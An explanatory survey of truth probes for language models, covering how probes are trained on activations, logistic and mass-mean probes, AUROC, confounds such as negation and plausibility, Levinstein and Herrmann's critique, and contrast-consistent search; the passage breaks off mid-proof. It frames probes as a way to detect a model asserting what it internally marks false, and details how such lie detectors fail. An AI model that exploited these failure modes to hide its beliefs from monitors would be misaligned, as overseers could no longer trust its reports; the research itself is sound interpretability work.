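# Negation, polarity and plausibility as confounds in probing language models for truth

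## What is a truth probe, and what is it trained on?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a large language model, meaning the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and labels the text the model was processing true or false. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false text. A user cannot tell from the output alone whether the model lacked the correct information or had it and produced something else. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for a sign of truth in the model's internal state. A reliable sign could be used to flag false statements before a user sees them, and might reveal when a model produces a statement that its internal state marks as false.

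Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained an early probe that classified simple statements such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" as true or false with an average accuracy of up to 83%. Probes of this kind did much worse on statements containing "not". Researchers therefore suspected that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences, and much of the later research tries to identify that feature and determine whether any signal for truth remains without it.

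### From a statement to a stored vector

To build a probe, a researcher starts with statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Japan" (false), and feeds them to the language model one at a time. The model splits each statement into tokens, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries. The researcher picks one layer, stores the activation at the last token of each statement, and labels it "true" or "false". The researcher then trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activation alone. The language model does not change.

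Probes usually use the activation at the last position because information in these models flows only forwards. In "The earth is round", the activation over "The" cannot contain anything about roundness, while the activation over "round" can draw on the whole sentence (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). The paper's statements all ended in a full stop, and in a first check it made little difference whether the probe used the full stop or the word before it.

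An experiment also supports the choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied single activations from the second run into the first. Most copies changed the verdict little. Copies over the city's name pushed it towards TRUE, as expected, but so did copies over the end of the statement and its full stop. The model therefore has information about the whole statement at that point and uses it later. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop to the last word because the largest differences between activations over the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so that all statements ending in "China" formed one cluster.

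In the largest model that Marks and Tegmark studied, with 70 billion parameters, the pattern held for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. When a model writes its own answer, the end of that answer may be the wrong place to probe. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that the signal concentrates in the tokens that give the exact answer.

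There is no comparable convention for which layer to probe. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs from the copying experiment. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses the layer where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses Azaria and Mitchell's method, tries many layers and keeps the one that does best on a development set.

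### Fitting a truth direction

Most current probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector of their own, which picks out a direction in the space of activations, and if true and false statements separate along it, researchers speak of a truth direction. The most common way to find the weights is logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

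$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ is the mean activation over the training set and $w$ is the vector of weights. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result reads as a probability. Subtracting the mean puts the zero point in the middle of the data, and the probe then does without a constant term. Training searches for the $w$ that makes the following sum as small as possible, with $y_i=1$ for a true statement, $y_i=0$ for a false one, and $p_i$ for the probe's output:

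$$-\sum_i\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

A confident wrong answer adds a great deal to the sum, a hesitant one only a little.

Marks and Tegmark proposed an alternative that needs no search, the mass-mean probe. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the mean activation of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}}=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p_{\text{mm}}(h)=\sigma\big(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top}h\big)$$

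Here too, the overall mean is first subtracted from the activations. A corrected version, $\sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h)$, does better on test statements from the same source as the training data. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around the mean of their own class. This version amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method.

Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe can give different directions from the same data. For example, truth might shift the activation along one direction while an unrelated property, such as the size of the city, shifts it along another that is not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to cancel the interference, which improves classification but moves the probe away from the direction that encodes truth. The mass-mean probe subtracts one group's average activation from the other's,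 so the unrelated property, which has the same average in both groups, cancels out.

That advantage disappears when the other property is correlated with truth in the training data. If truth adds a vector $a$ to the activation, and another property adds a vector $b$ in exactly the same training statements, then the difference of means is $a+b$, and the data can't be used to separate the two vectors. Logistic regression can't separate them either, because both properties predict every label equally well. Separating them requires training statements in which one property occurs without the other.

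### Accuracy, AUROC and scores below chance

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50%. The probe labels a statement true if its score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. A badly placed threshold can lower accuracy even when the probe has found the right direction. For example, a probe that gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.7 would label them all true and reach only 50%, although its scores separate the two groups perfectly.

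AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The probe in the example has an AUROC of 1. A probe whose scores are unrelated to truth has an AUROC of about 0.5.

A value near 0, unlike one near 0.5, means that the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one. A probe cannot do this by accident on hundreds of statements. It must be responding to something strongly related to truth, but with the sign reversed on the test data, so reversing its scores would make it nearly perfect. Poulis and colleagues call this inverted separation, and they saw it at some layers when they applied a probe trained on affirmative statements to negated ones. Accuracy well under 50% on balanced data also indicates a reversed sign,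 because a misplaced threshold alone would normally make the probe give every statement the same label, leaving accuracy at about 50%.

### What can stand in for truth

A good score shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label, but that may not be truth. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a known problem from image recognition. If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand, and will then label a cow on a beach a camel. The background is a confound, a property that correlates with the label in the training data, so a classifier can learn it instead. "The Earth orbits the sun" is true, but it is also a common belief, fit for a textbook and free of negation. Training a probe on such sentences and their false counterparts does not favor truth over these other properties.

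Some of these properties have names that recur in the literature. Polarity is whether a statement is grammatically affirmative or negated. "The city of Paris is in France" is affirmative and "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is negated, though both are true. Association is whether the two things a statement names belong together, regardless of what the statement claims about them. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but its association is as strong as that of "The city of Paris is in France".

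Likelihood is the probability that the language model itself assigns to a text, which one gets by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. As a measure of truth it is poor in its raw form, because long sentences and rare words push it down. In Azaria and Mitchell's tests, the model OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". Researchers therefore often use perplexity, which averages over the length of the text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, define it for a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ as

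$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

so that low perplexity means likely text.

Plausibility is a looser concept, referring to how expected or credible a statement seems. "The city of Toronto is in the United States" and "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" are both false, but the first is plausible and the second is absurd. The zebra sentence comes from Azaria and Mitchell's data and is used by Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. They measure plausibility by perplexity, but concede that this is a rough stand-in because models often assign similar perplexity to sentences that were in their training data and sentences that were not.

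### The starting point: Azaria and Mitchell

Azaria and Mitchell found no existing collection of clearly true or clearly false statements on several unconnected topics, so they built one with 6,084 sentences: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 general scientific facts. They made all but the scientific facts by filling sentence templates from tables. A true statement paired an item with its own entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one paired it with the entry from another row chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. Nearly all the sentences were affirmative.

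Azaria and Mitchell mainly used OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook with 32 layers. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and an output between 0 and 1. They trained a separate probe for each of five depths of the model. Each probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about a topic such as animals.

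The probes did best at layer 20, where their accuracy averaged 71%, with about 81% on cities and on companies but little over 60% on animals and elements. On a second model, LLaMA-2-7b, the best average was 83%. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples and comparing the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" was 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing. A probe on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, also reached 54%. Servedio and colleagues later repeated the experiments and got closely matching figures. Newer models give cleaner results. On the same sentences, Haller and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.96 for probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

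Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate, and that it differs from the probability they assign to the sentence. To support this, they trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, and it fitted only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. They reasonably inferred that the probe was too small to memorize the sentences and must have found some regularity, but that regularity need not be truth.

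Because of how Azaria and Mitchell made the false statements, their probes could also have learned association or plausibility. Substituting a random entry from another row usually produces a pair that does not belong together, and often an absurd one. In every topic that comes from a table, true statements therefore pair strongly associated terms and tend to be plausible, while false ones mostly do neither. Testing on a held-out topic rules out topic-specific knowledge but not a confound that all the topics share. Azaria and Mitchell came close to raising this problem. When they applied their probes to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the probes classified about 70% as true although fewer than half were, and they wondered whether the probe accepted whatever seemed plausible. At layer 28 the accuracy was 64% with an AUROC of 0.76, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased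 the accuracy to 71%.

Servedio and colleagues tested part of this by rebuilding the five table-based topics so that each false statement had a perplexity below 1.1 times that of its true counterpart. The scores of probes trained on the original sentences fell from about 83% to 74% on LLaMA-2-7b, and from about 72% to 65% on OPT-6.7b. The new sets are small, with little more than a hundred statements about animals, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it suggests that easy false statements inflated the original scores but did not account for all of the probes' success. The concern remains in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which lists among its limitations that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

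Negated statements would have been a simple way to separate truth from association, but Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contained almost none. Their paper includes a short table of extra examples, in which the probe gave low scores to "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both statements are false, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have got them right.

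## What happens when a truth probe meets the word "not"?

In 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model and tested them on sentences containing "not". Probes that labelled about four in five affirmative statements correctly did worse than chance on most of the negated test sets. In the paper, later published in *Philosophical Studies*, they also argue that labelled statements cannot guarantee that a probe has learned truth. The experiments used a single model from early 2023, but the argument would apply to any model.

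### The negated test sets

Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's LLaMA-30B, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, and trained probes on layers 52, 56 and 60. They chose late layers because they expected the model to process grammar and wording before the truth of a statement. They added a seventh dataset to the original six, consisting of 10,000 statements about capitals that Azaria and Mitchell had supplied. For each dataset and layer, they took the most accurate of ten probes. On affirmative statements, accuracy was 0.97 for capitals, 0.87 to 0.88 for cities, 0.81 to 0.83 for scientific facts, and 0.69 to 0.79 for companies and chemical elements. The statements about capitals overlap heavily with those about cities.

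They then negated some of the scientific facts and some of the statements about companies. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false. This gave them two test sets, NegFacts and NegCompanies, each with roughly equal numbers of true and false statements. They started with negation because, in the standard mathematical treatment of belief, anyone who assigns a probability to a statement also assigns one to its negation, and the two add up to 1. If a probe's scores reflect something like the model's beliefs, they should roughly follow that pattern.

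Some of the probes trained only on affirmative statements from other datasets, so that a probe tested on NegFacts had never seen the scientific facts in any form. Others trained on all seven affirmative datasets and on one of the negated sets. In that case a probe tested on NegFacts had already seen the affirmative versions of its test sentences, together with the 550 sentences of NegCompanies. The accuracies were:

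| Layer | Facts | NegFacts, affirmative training only | NegFacts, NegCompanies added to training | Companies | NegCompanies, affirmative training only | NegCompanies, NegFacts added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

When the probe was trained only on affirmative statements, five of its six accuracies on negated statements were below 0.5. The reversal was clear for facts but much less so for companies. Guessing on 550 sentences gives an accuracy that varies by about two percentage points around 0.5, so the 0.46 for companies is barely distinguishable from guessing. At the last layer, the probe did slightly better than chance on companies.

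### What an accuracy of 0.37 suggests

A probe that completely ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the affirmative version. Because negation reverses the truth value, the probe's correct and incorrect labels would swap, so a probe with an accuracy of 0.82 on the affirmative facts would score about 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 on NegFacts. A probe that handled negated statements as well as affirmative ones would score 0.82 again. A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation" would label every sentence in NegFacts false, which is right about half the time.

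The observed accuracy of 0.37 to 0.41 lies between that of the blind probe and that of the probe that rejects every negated sentence. Guessing would rarely score this low, even on only 200 test sentences. The probes' labels must still partly follow the affirmative content, perhaps the fact that "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together. But "not" also changes many of the labels, since otherwise the accuracy would be about half what it is.

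The figure does not settle how "not" changes them. One possibility is that the probe keeps the affirmative label for a share $a$ of the sentences and correctly reverses it for the others. Another is that it keeps the affirmative label for a share $b$ and guesses on the rest. If these shares do not depend on whether the original label was right, then

$$0.18\,a+0.82\,(1-a)=0.37\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx 0.70$$

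$$0.18\,b+0.50\,(1-b)=0.37\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\approx 0.41$$

The probe handles negation properly in 30% of the sentences in the first case and in none in the second, but its accuracy is the same in both.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold. If "not" lowers every score, accuracy moves towards 0.5, and the ranking could be closer to a full inversion than 0.37 suggests. An AUROC would show this, as would comparing each statement's score with that of its negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann give only accuracies for the negated sets. The baseline of 0.18 is approximate, because NegFacts negates only some of the facts, and the probes' accuracy on those may not be 0.82.

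Adding negated sentences to the training data raised the probes' accuracy to between 0.53 and 0.63. Levinstein and Herrmann considered this surprisingly poor because the probes had seen the affirmative versions of the test sentences. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

This is a reasonable conclusion for the original probes, but the second experiment supports it less than it seems to. The seven affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 statements, so the 550 negated ones made up only about 3% of the training data, and a probe could get many of them wrong without raising its total loss much. Training on the affirmative versions may also have hurt accuracy on the negated ones. If the activations for "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" are similar, a probe that has learned to label the first true will tend to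 label the second true as well.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attribute the failure to the language model instead of the probe. In their tests, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for all six in the more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard, but the difference between the two models means that the LLaMA-30B figures can't be used to predict how a probe would do on a current model.

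### Why labels cannot single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more negated sentences in the training data would produce better probes. They have a more general objection, which such data would not remove. On any practical set of statements, many other properties fit the labels as well as truth does. They list eleven of these. Some are narrower than truth:

- true and contains no negation
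- true and commonly believed
- true and easy to verify online
- true and written in the style of Wikipedia
- true and socially acceptable to assert

Others are broader, such as "true or asserted in textbooks", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "true or ambiguous". "Accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X" do not mention truth. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe for any of the eleven would have done very well on the original datasets.

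Let P be some property other than truth. "True and P" matches the labels if every true statement in the dataset has P, and "true or P" matches them if no false statement has P. Only a statement that breaks the relevant condition can distinguish the property from truth. For "true and commonly believed", this means a truth that few people believe, and for "true or asserted in textbooks", a falsehood that textbooks repeat. NegFacts was informative because it contained true statements with a negation in them, which the affirmative datasets lacked.

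This resembles the problem of the cows on grass and the camels on sand, but it is harder to fix. A researcher who suspects that an image classifier has learned the background can photograph cows on a beach, and anyone can still see that the animals are cows. Breaking the correlation between truth and acceptance by informed people often makes the labels less certain, because it requires statements on which informed people are wrong or divided, and nobody is in a position to label those reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann give examples of statements that a researcher would have to leave out: "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time", "France is hexagonal", and a claim that a minimum wage of $15 would increase unemployment. Leaving out such statements makes the labels reliable, but it also creates the confound, because informed people agree about everything that remains.

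The statements must also be ones that the language model could have learned from its training text, which favors facts that many documents repeat. But people want truth probes largely for statements whose truth they don't know. They can't label these statements for the probe's training data, so the probe has to generalize to them, and nobody can check whether it does.

Mislabeled statements can make another property fit the labels better than truth does. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, not unambiguously true. A probe for common belief would match the statement's "true" label, while a probe for truth might not.

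### Which rivals can better data eliminate?

The objection applies to some rivals more than others. A researcher can rule out "contains no negation" by adding negated statements and "in the style of Wikipedia" by rewriting sentences, and neither change makes the labels less certain. Marks and Tegmark built their curated datasets partly for this purpose. They found that a probe trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on other negated statements than a probe trained on the affirmative statements alone.

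Popular belief is harder to rule out, but some statements help. Many people believe that "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", though it is false and its label is not seriously disputed. "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, is true, but most people have no belief about it. Such statements separate truth from popular belief, but not from expert opinion or the content of reference works, because the labels come from those sources.

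Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a way to get labels without relying on anyone's beliefs about the world. The prompt describes a random draw from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the probe scores the statement "The ball drawn is purple". The correct probability is 0.4. Because the urn is made up, the model cannot rely on what people commonly write about it. However, a probe that succeeds here may be responding to information in the prompt, which the model may not store in the same way as facts it learned in training.

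Some items on the list are less serious rivals to truth than others. A probe can learn a property only if the activations contain it, and it's hard to see why a language model would represent whether a statement is easy to verify online. Whether people commonly assert a statement is a more worrying rival, since this plainly helps a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that truth may help too. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and a model whose only task is to predict the next token might likewise do better by representing what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and direct their criticism at the methods for measuring those beliefs.

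### When does a signal count as the model's own?

Even if a probe predicted truth correctly in every sentence, its scores might still not be the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to explain why. A man is paid for accurate forecasts of share prices. His only source is an uncle who is always wrong, so he forecasts the opposite of whatever the uncle expects. His forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what the uncle tells him, but they are not the opinions of the uncle, who buys shares based on his own bad predictions.

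Training penalizes a truth probe for wrong labels, so the probe will use whatever information in the activations helps it predict them, even if the language model uses that information quite differently. Similarly, the probe may report a probability of 0.9 because that value reduces its loss, even if the model isn't 90% confident of anything.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes with language models' answers about negated geographic statements. In two base models, which have not had the additional training that turns models into assistants, the probes separated true from false statements perfectly. The answers of one of these, OLMo 2, distinguished true from false only weakly, with a sensitivity of 0.80, where 0 means no distinction. The answers of the other, from the Apertus family, had a sensitivity of −0.88, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones. The base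 models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the same kind of statement perfectly, which suggests that the gap between probes and answers depends on the model.

Levinstein and Herrmann use Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* to say what is missing in such cases. Harding, a philosopher, sets out three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property, and explains how to test each one: the pattern has information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

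**Information.** A successful probe is enough to establish this. Let $Z$ be the label and $h$ the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $Z$:

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\;\ge\;H(Z)-L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $L$ is the probe's expected loss per statement, using the same loss that logistic regression minimizes. The inequality holds because no probe can have an expected loss below $H(Z\mid h)$. If half the statements are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so if a probe's expected loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the label.

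This condition is easy to satisfy, because the result depends on which statements one tests. If true statements always pair things that belong together and false ones never do, activations that encode only association carry complete information about truth. The same holds for a set of only negated statements, with the sign reversed. The information disappears only when affirmative and negated statements are mixed in equal numbers.

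**Use.** Harding's test is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, so she requires a change that makes every successful probe less certain, provided the probe is a plausible stand-in for how those layers could read it. The change must also leave the outputs of probes for all other properties roughly the same. The uncle fails this test because his investments don't depend on the nephew's corrected forecasts. In the journal version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann similarly think it makes sense to call an internal state a belief if it tracks truth and guides what the model does.

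The third condition, misrepresentation, is meant to explain mistakes. If a model represents truth, an activation should be able to mark a false statement as true and so lead the model to make an error. The test is to push the activation towards the correct label, again without disturbing other properties, and see whether the output improves. Harding mentions that such errors can come from a fault in the earlier layers or from a change in the kind of input the model receives.

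Not all philosophers accept the full set of conditions. Harding describes them as building blocks for a theory of representation, but thinks researchers could treat them in practice as roughly necessary and sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to information and use but rejects misrepresentation as a criterion. The disagreement matters little for truth probes at present, because most of the published evidence concerns information and a smaller part concerns use.

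Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts on statements by shifting its activations along a probe's direction. Such experiments show that the model does not simply ignore what the probe has found, but they are less good at showing which property that is. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two concerns from earlier research, that an intervention may leave some of the target information in place and that most of its effect may come from damage to properties that correlate with the target. The paper also finds shortcomings in the studies that raised these concerns, so it is uncertain how much the concerns matter in practice.

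However, the second worry is hard to avoid for the rivals on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. In Harding's test, the researcher must change truth while holding common belief fixed, and use a separate probe to confirm that common belief has stayed the same. If every true statement in the data is commonly believed and no false one is, the truth probe and the common-belief probe would train on identical labels and would therefore be the same probe. Marks and Tegmark combined curated data with causal tests, but they list as a limitation that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with simple, uncontroversial statements.

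## Does training a probe without labels avoid the problem?

A probe trained on labels can learn any feature that happens to match them, so one response is to train it without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and they expected few other features inside a language model to follow that pattern, so CCS searches the activations for a direction that does. It can also train on statements whose truth nobody knows.

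### How CCS works

CCS starts from contrast pairs, each made of two texts that give opposite answers to the same question. Burns and colleagues made them by answering a question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A statement and its negation, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", also form a pair. The researcher runs both texts through the language model and stores an activation for each. For pair $i$, $h_i^+$ is the activation for the affirmative text, which may be true or false, and $h_i^-$ is the activation for the other.

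The two members differ in truth, but they also differ in a much more obvious way: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", or only one contains "not". To hide this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its own group:

$$\tilde h_i^+=h_i^+-m^+,\qquad \tilde h_i^-=h_i^--m^-$$

Here $m^+$ is the mean over all affirmative members and $m^-$ is the mean over all the others. Subtracting these means gives both groups a mean of zero, so the groups no longer form two separate clusters. In practice, the activations are also rescaled.

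A linear probe turns the two normalized activations into scores between 0 and 1, $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$. Training looks for the weights that minimize

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a score of 0.5, so the confidence loss, the term with the minimum, penalizes any pair in which neither score is close to 0. For the pair about Paris and France, some possible scores have these losses:

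| Score for "is in France" | Score for "is not in France" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To classify a pair, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and reported the more accurate one, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also described a way to choose the reading without labels.

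As with labeled probes, the scores are not degrees of belief because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, scores of 0.99 and 0.01 always give a lower loss than scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

The last row shows an advantage of CCS over the probes of Azaria and Mitchell. A probe that responds only to association gives both members of the pair a high score and so has a large loss. Training on pairs therefore rules out one of the main confounds in affirmative data, but it doesn't rule out properties that differ between the two members, most obviously polarity.

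A probe that gives 0.968 to every affirmative statement and 0.035 to every negated one has a consistency loss of $(0.968-0.965)^2\approx 0.00001$ and a confidence loss of $0.035^2\approx 0.0012$ on every pair. The total is slightly lower than in the top row of the table. But the probe labels both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" true, so its accuracy is 50% if half of the affirmative statements are true. CCS depends on the normalization to keep training away from this degenerate solution.

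### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, among them T5, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics, story endings and yes-no questions about a passage. They left T0 out of the averages because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five models, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for choosing between the two answers using the models' own probabilities, corrected for bias towards one answer. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 percentage points against 6.1. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%.

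When prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may have encoded correct answers that it did not output, or it may have done worse simply because the prompt was unusual. Burns and colleagues noted that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and the prefix with wrong answers did little harm to the accuracy of most other models. When CCS used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that produces the output, this prefix lowered its accuracy too, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

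These experiments provided little evidence about negation inside a sentence, because the members of a pair mostly differed in a final label such as "positive" or "negative". Accuracy was just 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model tested with the decoder-only design that most chatbots now use. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler later used CCS as a baseline for their own truth classifier.

### CCS on statements and their negations

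Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA-30B with plain statements and their negations, taken from the scientific facts and the statements about companies. The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, depending on the training run. Normalization did not help. For three layers they report:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
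|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes' scores tracked whether a statement was negated. Almost all of the affirmative statements scored near 1, although only about half of them were true.

Layer 52 is different. A loss as low as 0.013 requires one score near 0 and the other near 1 in most pairs, so an average of 0.389 means the probe preferred the affirmative member in roughly two pairs out of five. It was sorting the pairs by some property that Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify. The probe's accuracy of 0.502 shows that this property was unrelated to truth.

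The probes in the table were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 units. Normalization gives both groups a mean of zero, so any weighted sum of the activation's entries also averages zero in both groups. A linear probe can therefore hardly score nearly all affirmative statements high and nearly all negated ones low. A nonlinear probe can use other differences, such as how the entries vary together. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several methods and settings with similar outcomes, so the poor accuracy probably doesn't depend on the hidden layer, but the clean split by polarity might depend on it. They agree that a better normalization could probably hide the negation, and they base their case against CCS on a logical argument.

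### Why coherence cannot single out truth

Let $x$ be a statement and $P$ any property it might have, such as being commonly believed. The negation of "$x$ is true and has $P$" is "$x$ is false or lacks $P$", so the probabilities of these two claims add up to 1:

$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1$$

In the same way, $\Pr(x\vee P)+\Pr(\neg x\wedge\neg P)=1$. A probe that scores affirmative statements by $\Pr(x\wedge P)$ and their negations by $\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)$ is perfectly consistent, and if its scores are near 0 and 1, it has almost no loss. If $P$ means that $x$ is commonly believed, the probe rejects the true but little-known statement "Scandium has the atomic number of 21" and accepts its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann add that testing a probe against all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but leave many besides truth.

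The argument is valid, but some of these rivals are less natural than they look. The probe in the example applies different rules to the two members of a pair. The affirmative sentence has to be true and commonly believed, while the negated one only has to be true or to deny something that is not commonly believed. If the probe applied "true and commonly believed" to both, it would give both sentences about scandium a score near 0, and the consistency loss would be close to 1. So CCS penalizes many of the properties that a probe trained on labels could pick up instead of truth. The most difficult rivals apply the same rule to a statement and its negation. One example is whether a particular person who doesn't contradict himself would agree with the sentence.

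### The proof by Farquhar and colleagues

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made the logical point more general. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any way of sorting the questions into two classes. Let $g(q)$ be 1 or 0 for each question $q$, according to any rule at all, and let the probe output $p^+=g(q)$ and $p^-=1-g(q)$. Then

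$$\big[g-(1-(1-g))\big]^2=0,\qquad \min\{g,\,1-g\}^2=0$$

The loss is zero, and the probe's prediction for each question is $g(q)$.

A further theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. It uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original one favors low scores: among probes that give every text the same score $k$, the original loss $(2k-1)^2+k^2$ is smallest at $k=0.4$ instead of 0.5. The corrected version takes the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and squares it. Now take any trained probe and any other classification $g$. For each question on which the two disagree, replace both scores by 1 minus their value. The prediction for that question flips. The consistency loss stays the same because

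$$\big[(1-p^+)-p^-\big]^2=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2$$

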